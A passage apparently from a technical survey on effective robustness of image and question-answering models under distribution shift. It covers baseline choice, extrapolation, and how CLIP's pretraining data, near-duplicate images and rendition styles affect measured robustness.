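Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet classifiers to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, and these classifiers can serve as a second baseline. The two zero-shot CLIP models lie slightly above the ordinary line but below the line of these classifiers, so their ρ is positive against the first baseline and negative against the second. Models with only a new last layer trained on CLIP's features generally fell closer to the ordinary line than the zero-shot models did.

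### Fine-tuned models as the baseline in question answering

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) uses a baseline of fine-tuned language models. The study tested more than 350 models on a reference set, SQuAD, which contains questions about Wikipedia passages, and on 15 shifted question sets based on sources such as news articles, Amazon reviews and medical papers. The score is F1, which here measures the word overlap between a model's answer and a correct answer.

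All the models started from pretrained language models, so there was no equivalent of the ImageNet-only baseline. The team fitted the trend to models fine-tuned on the whole SQuAD training set. As a group, these models have a ρ of about 0 because the trend was fitted to them. That 0 isn't comparable with the fine-tuned CLIP model's 21 points, because only the CLIP figure includes the benefit of pretraining.

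Against this baseline, zero-shot models had a clearly positive ρ. So did models that received a few solved examples in their input, which is called in-context learning. The best fully fine-tuned model scored over ten points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, yet the two did about equally well on the shifted sets. Three other kinds of model stayed close to the baseline:

- models of different architectures, when fine-tuned in the same way
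- models fine-tuned by changing only a small share of the weights
- models trained with two methods that their developers had designed for robustness.

The amount of fine-tuning data mattered, as it had for CLIP. For large GPT-style models fine-tuned on a few examples, raising the number of examples from 16 to 1,024 improved the SQuAD score and lowered the average ρ.

A baseline of fully fine-tuned models is useful for comparing adaptation methods, such as testing whether in-context learning transfers better than fine-tuning. It can't show whether fine-tuned language models as a group are robust, because they define zero effective robustness. Similarly, if fine-tuned CLIP models set the trend, ρ would measure what interpolation adds to fine-tuning, but it wouldn't show whether the fine-tuned or interpolated model is more robust than an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

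### Why some comparisons survive a change of baseline

Many claims about robustness compare two models. Suppose model A has reference accuracy x_A and shifted accuracy y_A, and model B has x_B and y_B. Subtracting one ρ from the other gives

$$\rho(A)-\rho(B) = \big[y_A-\beta(x_A)\big]-\big[y_B-\beta(x_B)\big] = (y_A-y_B)-\big(\beta(x_A)-\beta(x_B)\big)$$

The baseline affects only the last bracket, which is the difference in shifted accuracy that the trend predicts from the difference in reference accuracy. If x_A and x_B are equal, the bracket is 0 for any baseline. If they are close, it is roughly their difference multiplied by the steepness of the trend at that point. For a line on the logit scale, the steepness is

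$$\beta'(x) = \frac{w\,\beta(x)\,\big(1-\beta(x)\big)}{x\,(1-x)}$$

The invented line from the worked example (w = 0.9, b = −0.5) rises by about 1.4 points for each point of reference accuracy near 86.5%. The interpolated CLIP model is 0.6 points more accurate than the fine-tuned one on ImageNet, so the line predicts that it will lead by 0.8 points under shift. It actually leads by 8.3 points, so its ρ is 7.5 points higher.

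The comparison with the zero-shot model depends much more on the line. The interpolated model is 10.2 points more accurate on ImageNet, so the line predicts a gain of 13.0 points under shift. The actual gain is 3.5 points, so ρ falls by 9.5 points. The next table repeats both calculations with a flatter and a steeper line. The lines are invented, so all the figures are illustrative.

| Line | Predicted lead over fine-tuned | Difference in ρ from fine-tuned | Predicted lead over zero-shot | Difference in ρ from zero-shot |
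|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter: w = 0.6, b = −0.5 | 0.7 | +7.6 | 10.0 | −6.5 |
| Original: w = 0.9, b = −0.5 | 0.8 | +7.5 | 13.0 | −9.5 |
| Steeper: w = 1.2, b = −0.5 | 0.8 | +7.5 | 13.8 | −10.3 |

Changing the slope by a third in either direction changes the interpolated model's lead over the fine-tuned model by only 0.1 points, but it changes the deficit against the zero-shot model by up to 3 points. With b at −0.5, the slope would have to be below about 0.2 for the interpolated model to have a higher ρ than the zero-shot model. With a slope that low, a ten-point gain on ImageNet would predict a gain of only about 3.5 points under shift, and none of the four lines fitted to real models predicts a gain that small. The claim that interpolation lowers CLIP's average ρ is therefore fairly safe, but the size of the drop is uncertain because it depends on the slope.

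Two models with similar reference accuracy can still be hard to compare if the trend is very steep. Taori and colleagues found that, above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. At that rate, the interpolated model's 0.6-point lead over the fine-tuned model on ImageNet would account for about 5 points of its 14.5-point lead on ImageNet-A. This estimate is rough because the 0.6 points are measured on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a proper comparison would use the 200 in ImageNet-A. Comparing the models at α = 0.4, where they are equally accurate on ImageNet, largely avoids the problem.

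### Predictions beyond the range of the baseline

The most accurate standard model in the 2020 study scores 84.7% on ImageNet. The fine-tuned CLIP model scores 86.2% and the interpolated one 86.8%, so their expected accuracies under distribution shift are extrapolations. The zero-shot model, at 76.6%, is well within the range of the standard models. Any comparison between zero-shot and interpolated CLIP therefore relies on a less certain prediction for the interpolated model.

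On ImageNet-V2, the extrapolation is short and probably harmless. Seven standard models in the study score above 83% on ImageNet, and all are within about 0.3 points of the line. But six of the seven are EfficientNets, so the top end of the baseline depends mostly on one family of networks.

A longer extrapolation can fail badly, as on ImageNet-A, where the trend bends at ResNet-50's accuracy. A line fitted only to models below the bend would have predicted near-zero accuracy for stronger models, so every later network would have had a large ρ.

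The scale of the fit matters most outside the range of the baseline models. The table gives the shifted accuracy predicted on each scale by a line through two of the models that Recht and colleagues tested, AlexNet (56.5% on ImageNet and 44.0% on ImageNet-V2) and their most accurate model (82.9% and 72.2%).

| Scale | At 20% reference accuracy | At 76.6% (zero-shot CLIP) | At 86.8% (interpolated CLIP) |
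|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | 5.0 | 65.5 | 76.4 |
| Probit | 13.6 | 64.7 | 77.2 |
| Logit | 15.0 | 64.5 | 77.4 |

The probit and logit predictions differ by at most 0.2 points at the two CLIP accuracies, so the choice between them hardly matters. The unscaled line gives different predictions, even though such lines fit ordinary models almost as well. It raises the interpolated model's ρ on ImageNet-V2 from 2.1 to 3.1 points and lowers the zero-shot model's from 6.0 to 5.0, which halves the gap between the two models.

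The difference is far larger for weak models. At 20% reference accuracy, switching from the logit to the unscaled line would add ten points to ρ. Below about 15%, the unscaled line predicts negative accuracies. This affects studies that follow ρ from the start of fine-tuning, when models can still be very inaccurate.

### Which models dominate the fit

Linear regression counts every model equally, so ten variants of one architecture have ten times the influence of a single unusual network. Bootstrapping also treats the variants as independent, which can make the line look more certain than it is.

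Models at the ends of the range have the most influence on the slope, and there are often few of them. In the ImageNet results that Taori and colleagues list, only six standard models score below 65%, while dozens score between 70% and 85%. Adding or removing a few weak networks could therefore change the slope more than adding many strong ones. This matters little on ImageNet-V2 because all the models lie close to the line.

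The six fine-tuned models in the first table of this section show the effect of removing one model from a small baseline. The weakest, the smaller CLIP model, scores 81.3% on ImageNet, and the other five score between 85.4% and 88.2%. Removing the smaller CLIP model lowers the slope from 1.87 to 1.34. The zero-shot model's lead in ρ over the interpolated model drops from 27 points to 18, partly because the zero-shot model's ImageNet accuracy of 76.6% is below that of all six models, so its predicted accuracy is an extrapolation. The interpolated model's lead over the fine-tuned one changes only from 6.3 to 6.9 points.

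### Averaging before or after the fit

Studies that use several shifted sets often report one average. They can average each model's shifted accuracies and fit a single line to the averages, as Crabbé and colleagues did, or fit a line for each shift and calculate ρ for each before averaging the ρ values. The two methods can give different values because an average of several logit lines is not a logit line.

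Suppose one shift follows the invented line and a harder one follows a line with w = 2.5 and b = −4.5. Two baseline models, with reference accuracies of 60% and 80%, lie exactly on both lines. Averaged over the two shifts, their accuracies are 24.8% and 47.0%. A line through these two averages predicts 59.5% for a model with 86.8% reference accuracy, while averaging the predictions of the separate lines gives 66.0%. Averaging the accuracies before fitting the line therefore makes the model's ρ 6.5 points higher. At a reference accuracy of 76.6%, between the two baseline models, the methods differ by only 1.2 points.

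Above ResNet-50's accuracy, the trend for ImageNet-A is much steeper than the trends for the other four ImageNet shifts. Fitting one line to the average over all five probably understates how well an ordinary model with 86% or 87% on ImageNet would do on them, and so overstates ρ for both the fine-tuned and the interpolated CLIP model.

Averages can also hide shifts where the usual pattern fails. Awadalla and colleagues found three such cases in question answering. On a new set of questions about Wikipedia, all models did nearly as well as on SQuAD, which left little room for differences in robustness. On DROP, which includes questions that require arithmetic, scores rose quickly once fine-tuned models passed about 70 on SQuAD, so a single straight line fits poorly. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with search results, most zero-shot and in-context models lost their advantage,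 and only the largest kept one.

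## How much of the measured robustness comes from the pretraining data?

Interpolation keeps part of the advantage that pretraining gave the zero-shot model, so the value of the result depends on where that advantage comes from. CLIP may have learned to recognise objects in a way that still works on unfamiliar kinds of images, in which case the advantage should carry over to shifts that nobody has tested yet. Or its 400 million training images may have included so many drawings, cartoons and odd camera angles that the shifted test sets are hardly new to it, in which case the advantage should carry over only to shifts that the pretraining data cover.

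### Five possible causes

The advantage appears in a comparison of two models with nearly the same architecture. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.1% on ImageNet and 22.2% on ImageNet-Sketch. OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder scores 59.9% on ImageNet, 16 points lower, but 35.5% on ImageNet-Sketch, 13 points higher.

CLIP differs from the ordinary network in several ways at once, and Alex Fang and colleagues tried to separate them in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They considered five possible causes:

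- the number of training pictures
- the distribution the pictures came from
- training on captions instead of class labels
- the sentences that describe the classes at test time
- the contrastive loss, the training objective that makes matching pairs similar and other pairs dissimilar.

To separate the effect of the captions from that of the pictures, the team needed pictures with both captions and labels. ImageNet has no captions, but many of its pictures came from Flickr, and an older release listed their web addresses. The team used these to recover the original title, description and tags of 463,622 training pictures, and called the result ImageNet-Captions. For 94% of the pictures, the text contains the name of the class. They then trained the same image encoder as a CLIP model on the captions and as an ordinary classifier on the labels. They also trained classifiers on parts of the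 set to compare models at similar reference accuracy. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all pictures | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 30% of pictures | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Labels, 40% of pictures | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels, all pictures | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

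The caption-trained model's accuracy on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R falls between those of the classifiers trained on 30% and 40% of the pictures. It does slightly worse than both on sketches and slightly better than both on ObjectNet. These differences are all much smaller than the gap between OpenAI's CLIP and an ordinary network. Starting from the text encoder of OpenAI's finished model raised ImageNet accuracy to as much as 38.3%, but the models stayed on the same trend.

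This leaves open whether captions help only when the pictures are more varied than ImageNet's. Fang and colleagues therefore also ran the opposite experiment, removing most of the language from a dataset on which CLIP training does produce robustness. The dataset was YFCC-15M, about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. They took an encoder trained on the pictures alone with SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one picture, and fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions. The two models had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet. Captions still supplied the labels, but the training used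 no language model.

The team dealt with the other causes more quickly. They tried over a hundred combinations of class names and sentence templates, including templates made of random words. Some raised ρ, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing a model's answers with random guesses also does. Models trained on ImageNet alone with several contrastive methods had little or no ρ. The team ran no new experiment on the number of pictures and relied on the earlier studies with smaller training sets.

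*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) extends those studies to web scale. It compares CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion captioned web images from LAION, a public collection. On tests that isolate single visual factors such as colour or size, models from all three subsets followed the same trend.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness. Captions matter indirectly, because they let developers collect varied pictures without paying anyone to label them. The experiments don't identify which feature of the distribution is responsible, and "diverse" could refer to many of them.

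### Six sources of web data

Fang and colleagues used only two sets of captioned pictures. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (*Quality Not Quantity*, 2022) trained CLIP models separately on six: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions (pictures and their HTML descriptions from unspecified websites), RedCaps (posts from 350 Reddit forums), Shutterstock and Wikipedia. Each set had 5 to 15 million pairs.

On ImageNet-V2, all six pretraining sources gave the same line. On the other shifts, the lines differed and no source was best everywhere. Shutterstock gave the best accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps gave the highest ρ on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than the rest on ImageNet-R. Wikipedia is more carefully curated, but it had no general advantage. If pretraining on web data produced a single, general robustness to distribution shift, one would expect the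 same sources to do best on every shift.

Mixing the sources diluted these strengths. Models trained on 7.5 million pairs from each of YFCC and LAION fell on a line between those of the two sources. Using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Averaging the class scores of two models, one trained on each source, also gave the mixture's line. Averaging the weights of zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP likewise gives an intermediate ρ.

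Nguyen and colleagues explain the dilution with a simple two-class setting like the one that Miller and colleagues used, but they drop the assumption that the classifier is independent of the shift. The centre of one class is at m in the training data, at μ in the reference test data and at μ′ in the shifted test data. Let s and s′ be the signal-to-noise ratios of the two test sets, meaning the distance of the centre from the origin divided by the standard deviation of the noise. With many dimensions and many training examples, the models' accuracies on the probit scale lie close to a line through chance level with

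$$\text{slope} = \frac{s'\,\cos(\mu', m)}{s\,\cos(\mu, m)}$$

The number of training examples and the details of the training algorithm cancel out, so the slope depends only on the two test sets and the direction of the training data. A source gives a steeper line the more its images resemble the shifted images relative to the reference images. For example, if s = s′ and source A has a cosine of 0.9 with the reference data and 0.54 with the shifted data, its slope is 0.6. If source B has cosines of 0.8 and 0.64, its slope is 0.8. For a model with 80% reference accuracy, the predicted accuracy under shift is 69.3% with source A and 75.0% with source B. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a mixture of two sources always has a slope between theirs. For a mixture with a slope of 0.7, the predicted accuracy would be 72.2%.

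They also use this setting to study LAION's filtering, which kept only picture-text pairs that one of OpenAI's CLIP models rated as similar, with a cut-off of 0.3. In the two-class setting, filtering data with a more robust model makes the slope steeper, though no steeper than the filtering model's own. If this holds for real pictures, some of the robustness of models trained on LAION may come from OpenAI's private data.

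The experiments used small models and no more than 30 million pairs. Nguyen and colleagues expect the pattern to hold at larger scale because changing the size of the training set usually moves models along a line without changing the line.

### What still matters after fine-tuning

These comparisons concern zero-shot models. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, asked which properties of the pretraining data still affect robustness after fine-tuning the whole network. They used the iWildCam wildlife photographs, on which pretrained networks follow a higher line than networks trained from scratch. They changed one property of the pretraining data at a time, fine-tuned standard networks on iWildCam and compared the resulting lines.

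| Pretraining data | Line after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 25,000 ImageNet pictures instead of 1.28 million | Lower, but clearly above training from scratch |
| 5,000 pictures | About the same as training from scratch |
| ImageNet's 1,000 classes merged into 232 | Slightly lower |
| Merged into 5 classes | Lower, but clearly above training from scratch |
| Only objects instead of only animals, about 600,000 pictures each | The same |
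| Four times as many classes, with a quarter of the pictures in each | The same |
| A third of the subclasses in each class, with the same number of pictures | The same |
| iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals instead of ImageNet | The same |
| Computer-generated fractals | Lower, but above training from scratch |
| 150,000 pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion | The same as 150,000 real pictures |

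The result for objects and animals is the most surprising, since the fine-tuned models have to recognise animals. Stray animals in the object pictures can't explain much of it, because only about 1% of sampled ImageNet pictures had both object and animal labels. The amount of pretraining data mattered most.

Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of pictures as a cause, but their finding concerns a different comparison. For a model tested without fine-tuning, more pictures from one source raise reference and shifted accuracy together, so the model moves along the source's line. For a fine-tuned model, the size of the pretraining set affects how much the network brings to the new task, and with too little pretraining it behaves like a network trained from scratch. The benefit levels off as the pretraining set grows. Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models trained on 15 million to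 400 million pairs, and all of them fell on the line of networks pretrained on ImageNet.

On this task, CLIP's web data gave ordinary fine-tuned models no more effective robustness than ImageNet did. But Wortsman and colleagues' interpolated CLIP model beat their fine-tuned one by 6.2 points on iWildCam's new cameras, at almost the same reference score. So ordinary fine-tuning can hide differences between pretrained models that interpolation partly recovers. It is less certain how far the findings in the table extend beyond iWildCam. On FMoW's satellite images, pretraining doesn't change the line at all, and Ramanujan and colleagues don't know which characteristic of a task determines whether it does.

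### Near copies of the test images

The shifted test sets may not be new to a model pretrained on web images. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch contain images found on Flickr and Google, and web-scale pretraining datasets also come from the internet. If robustness depends on how closely the pretraining data resemble the test data, some of the measured robustness may come from this similarity.

In an early check, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* removed test images that closely resembled pictures in YFCC100M, the part of CLIP's training data that was available. CLIP's accuracy then fell on ImageNet-V2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet, a synthetic set of altered ImageNet pictures. The team concluded that overlap with the training data could explain at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts. The evidence is weak, because test images with close matches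 on the web may be the most typical and therefore the easiest, in which case removing them would lower accuracy even if CLIP had never seen the matches.

A better test changes the training data and leaves the test set alone. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2023) did this with LAION, measuring the similarity of two images by comparing the outputs of a CLIP image encoder. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had a near duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. For ImageNet's validation images, the figures were 0.14% in LAION-400M and 2.67% in ImageNet's training set. The accuracy of a CLIP model trained on LAION rose with similarity, from about 35% on sketches with no close match to up to 69% on those with duplicates.

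To find out how much of CLIP's performance depends on such matches, the team made LAION as unlike the test set as ImageNet is. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar. If the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION picture whose similarity to the sketch was above 0.6. They started with 200 million deduplicated LAION pictures and added ImageNet's training pictures with simple captions. Then they trained a new CLIP model on each pruned version. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

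| Training data | Pictures removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 |
| Pruned against all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

Removing the training images that closely match a test set lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.4 points on ImageNet-R. ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet had few close matches to remove, and accuracy on them hardly changed. According to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, an ImageNet-trained model with 68.3% reference accuracy would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the pruned model's effective robustness ρ is about 31 points, compared with about 36 for the unpruned model. The close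 matches account for roughly a seventh of the effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, and the rest must come from something else in the data.

The procedure removes only close matches, so if a test image shows a sketched dog, sketches of cats and chairs can stay in the training data. The team pointed this out and left open whether CLIP could combine photographs of dogs with sketches of other things to recognise a sketched dog.

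### Removing a whole style

A year later, an overlapping group of researchers tried to remove every rendition, whatever it showed (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Pictures that preserved fine surface detail counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified surfaces, such as cartoons and sketches, counted as renditions. They used most of these labels to train classifiers, which they set so strictly that 98% of the pictures accepted from a validation set were of the right kind. This discarded many usable pictures but left two clean sets, LAION-Natural with about 57 million pictures and LAION-Rendition with about 16 million.

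The team also applied the classifiers to the test sets. In several, including ImageNet-R, at least 5% of the pictures were of the wrong kind, so the team made cleaned versions of these too. They then trained CLIP models on three datasets of equal size: LAION-Natural, a version of it with 13 million natural pictures replaced by renditions, and a random sample of LAION. The table gives the models' average accuracy in per cent on the cleaned test sets, five of photographs and seven of renditions.

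| Training data, 57 million pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions but none on photographs. The middle row matters because LAION-Natural also lacks the many pictures that the classifiers labeled ambiguous. Adding only renditions restored the accuracy, so the loss did not come from discarding the ambiguous pictures. The pattern held when the team varied the training set from 4 to 57 million examples.

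Mayilvahanan and colleagues also plotted effective robustness relative to networks trained on ImageNet. On three photographic shifts, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the model trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, its effective robustness was much lower. They conclude that CLIP does well on renditions largely because its training data included renditions, and that it generalises only slightly to unseen styles.

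### Why both results can hold

The measurements in the 2023 and 2024 papers don't conflict, although the 2024 paper describes its result as a direct challenge to the earlier one. The researchers applied their new classifiers to the training set they had pruned in 2023 against all six test sets. At least 6.4% of it still consisted of renditions, compared with at least 7.9% of the LAION data before pruning. By these conservative estimates, the pruning had removed about 4 million of 16 million renditions, leaving 12 million from which CLIP could still learn what drawn objects look like.

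In the 2024 experiment, renditions made up 23% of the training set with 13 million added and an estimated 8 to 14% of the random sample, yet accuracy on renditions differed by only about a point. A cut from 7.9% to 6.4% should therefore make little difference, while a cut to almost zero makes a large one. The team also found that a model trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. This fits a possibility left open in 2023, that CLIP can combine photographs of an object with drawings of other things if it has seen enough drawings.

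The first study shows that CLIP's ρ on ImageNet-Sketch does not come mainly from having seen near copies of the test images, but the second shows that CLIP does depend on having seen the style. This dependence may not matter to someone who wants a model that recognises drawings, because CLIP does recognise them, but it matters to anyone who reads a high ρ on ImageNet-R as a sign that CLIP would cope with a kind of picture missing from the web. Researchers can also correct for pretraining data by controlling for accuracy on a second test set that resembles those data.

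At α = 0.5, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch contribute two fifths of the interpolated CLIP model's average lead over the fine-tuned model, and the photographic sets contribute the rest. On the two rendition sets, interpolation probably preserves mainly what CLIP learned from drawings in its pretraining data. One can't check this directly for the original CLIP because OpenAI has not released its pretraining data.

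The lead on photographic test sets looks less dependent on style, since the model trained on LAION-Natural kept its ρ on them. But a filter based on texture does not remove photographs of cluttered rooms or those taken from unusual angles or in poor light, so LAION-Natural may contain many photographs like those in ObjectNet. The 2024 experiment did not test for that.

### Tests on which CLIP's advantage is smaller

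If CLIP's robustness reflects what its pretraining data cover, it should shrink on changes that are rare on the web. Synthetic shifts are one way to test this. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* compared CLIP with ImageNet networks of the same architectures on blurred, noisy and restyled pictures and under deliberate attacks. CLIP's robustness was 11.8% lower on average across these very different tests. Its effective robustness was comparable to that of the ImageNet networks, without the large advantage it has on natural shifts. Its relative robustness was considerably worse. The researchers suspect that the altered pictures are missing from the pretraining data. Their overlap check against YFCC100M is consistent with this, but it covered only part of those data.

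One weakness comes from the captions CLIP was trained on. Writing the name of a wrong class several times across each ImageNet picture lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ViT-B/16 from 84.2% to 80.1%, and that of CLIP with the same architecture from 66.9% to 45.6%. CLIP answered with the written class for 25% of the pictures, compared with 0.02% for the ordinary network. *From What to How* (2025) likewise found that CLIP handles text in images and ambiguous class names worse than linear classifiers, although it resists misleading visual cues better.

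Even on unedited photographs, CLIP's advantage depends on what is unusual about the picture. Tu and colleagues used ImageNet-X, a version of the ImageNet validation set with labels for what is unusual about each picture, to compare 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models. For each feature, they fitted a trend between overall accuracy and accuracy on pictures with that feature. CLIP was above the trend for six of the ten features, including unusual colour, texture and size. It was below the trend for unusual poses and partly visible objects, and no different from other models for unusual backgrounds.

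These results are hard to reconcile with CLIP's high ρ on ObjectNet, whose makers deliberately varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. CLIP's ρ may be high there because ObjectNet also differs from ImageNet in ways that web data prepare CLIP for, such as containing many phone photographs taken in people's homes. The pretraining source mattered here too, as models trained on LAION did better with unusual shapes and models trained on OpenAI's data did better with unusual poses and backgrounds.

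CounterAnimal, a set that Wang and colleagues built in 2024, tests the effect of backgrounds more directly. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, chosen to expose weaknesses in CLIP models that tests such as ImageNet had missed. Half of the set shows animals in typical surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, and the other half shows them in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models do worse on the unusual half, by 15 points for one large model, which suggests that it relies on backgrounds to recognise animals.

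The gap may have causes other than the background, though. To check this, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used a segmentation model, which divides a picture into separate objects, to cut out the animal and place it on plain grey. If backgrounds caused the whole gap, it should have disappeared, but it shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. With a different method, which marks the animal for the model but leaves the background visible, it shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. They conclude that the unusual half is about 8 to 10 points harder for reasons other than the background.

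The grey-background result is more informative than the other method's, which still lets the background influence the answer. The masks seem to work. On Waterbirds, where backgrounds are known to mislead, the grey-background method raised CLIP's accuracy on its worst group from 83.6% to 96.0%. The team used the correct label to choose the right object in each picture. That label isn't available in practice, but a method without it gave nearly the same gap on CounterAnimal, 8.8 points. However, cutting out the animal doesn't remove every difference that comes with an unusual setting. A polar bear on grass may also be further away, partly hidden or in an odd posture.

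Backgrounds explain about two fifths of the gap by the more favourable method. The rest is a difference in difficulty that would probably affect other models too, so the raw gap doesn't measure robustness. A cleaner design shows the same objects against many backgrounds, so that a change of setting doesn't also bring harder objects. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes such a benchmark, which places 33 ImageNet classes in water, snow, forest, desert and indoor scenes.

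## Do the gains survive when accuracy is controlled on several test sets?

ImageNet accuracy is a natural control for models trained on ImageNet because it measures how well they do the task they were trained for, but zero-shot CLIP was trained on different data. If CLIP scores low on ImageNet partly because its images and labels are unfamiliar, the baseline trend predicts too little accuracy for CLIP on the shifted sets, and its ρ comes out too high. Shi and colleagues measured this effect by adding a second reference set, drawn from the same source as the pretraining data.

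### The ranking flips with the test set

The study began with 36 models trained on ImageNet and 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of captioned Flickr pictures. The ImageNet group included ordinary classifiers and CLIP models trained on captions of the form "A photo of a lemon". The shifted test set was ImageNet-V2. On the logit scale, each group lay close to its own straight line, so the researchers could compare the heights of the two lines.

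With ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis, the YFCC models' line was higher than the ImageNet models' line, except at very low accuracies. This is the familiar result that models trained on web data are more robust. When the team replaced ImageNet accuracy with accuracy on held-out YFCC pictures, the ImageNet models' line was mostly higher. Each model's ImageNet-V2 score was the same in both plots.

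The same thing happened with CIFAR-10.2 as the shifted set. Models trained on ImageNet did better than models trained on CIFAR-10 at equal CIFAR-10 accuracy, but worse at equal ImageNet accuracy. The ranking doesn't always reverse. On ImageNet-R, the YFCC models did better than the ImageNet models at equal ImageNet accuracy, but about the same at equal YFCC accuracy.

In all these comparisons, the group that seems more robust is the one trained on data that don't match the reference set. Its models have low reference accuracy for their quality, so their predicted accuracy under distribution shift is low too.

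### A plane instead of a line

The remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both reference accuracies at once. With x for accuracy on ImageNet and y for accuracy on the second set, the baseline trend becomes

$$\beta(x,y) = \operatorname{expit}\big(w_x \operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y \operatorname{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

We fit w_x, w_y and b to the baseline models by linear regression, as we did for the line. The trend on the logit scale is now a plane in three dimensions, and ρ is still the shifted accuracy minus the prediction. Shi and colleagues call this multi-ID effective robustness (ID stands for in-distribution) and the older version single-ID.

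A small example with invented values (w_x = 0.6, w_y = 0.4 and b = −0.4) shows how a plane can resolve the contradiction. Its three models lie exactly on the plane, and the figures are their accuracies in per cent.

| Model | ImageNet | Web pictures | Shifted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 60 | 50 | 46.1 |
| Trained on web pictures, strong | 60 | 70 | 54.5 |
| Trained on web pictures, weak | 40 | 50 | 34.5 |

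If we control only for ImageNet accuracy, we compare the ImageNet model with the strong web model, and the web model is more than eight points better under shift. If we control only for accuracy on web pictures, the comparison is with the weak web model, and the ImageNet model is almost 12 points better. All three models have a ρ of 0 when measured against the plane.

### Test sets labelled by their captions

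ImageNet comes with a labelled test set, but the pictures in YFCC and LAION have text instead of class labels. The team therefore searched the text for ImageNet class names, using the tags in YFCC and the whole caption in LAION, and kept a picture only if its text matched exactly one class. For every class with at least 100 such pictures, they kept 50 out of training for the test set. This gave test sets of 22,550 pictures in 451 classes for YFCC and 20,400 pictures in 408 classes for LAION. In each comparison, they used only the classes present in every test set involved.

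Captions make poor labels. A picture with "lemon" in its caption may show a lemon tart, and a picture of a lemon whose caption doesn't mention one never gets into the set. Wrong labels do little harm if they lower every model's score by a similar amount, because the regression can account for that. A bias that favours one group of models is more serious. Models trained on LAION's captions may have learned the errors typical of such captions, which would raise their LAION accuracy without making them better at recognising objects. The team argues that the labels are good enough because they give reasonable results.

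### Why the fit needs mixed training data

A plane fitted only to ImageNet models and web models rests on two narrow bands of points, which are not enough to test whether the surface between them is flat. The team therefore also trained models on mixtures of the two datasets, in several proportions. To vary accuracy, they also trained on between 5% and 50% of each dataset. The comparison of ImageNet with YFCC used 103 models, 54 of them trained on mixtures, and the comparison with LAION used 107, 56 of them trained on mixtures.

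As a check, the team fitted the plane without the mixed models and used it to predict their accuracies. For mixtures of ImageNet and LAION, the average error on ImageNet-V2 was 0.54 points, compared with 0.51 when the fit included the mixed models. On ObjectNet it was 2.91 points, compared with 1.47. The plane therefore describes the region between the two bands quite well without data from that region, though less well on ObjectNet.

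### How much better the plane fits

The table shows the fits for all the models in each comparison. Each cell gives the value with one control, then the value with two. The error is the average distance between predicted and actual accuracy, in points.

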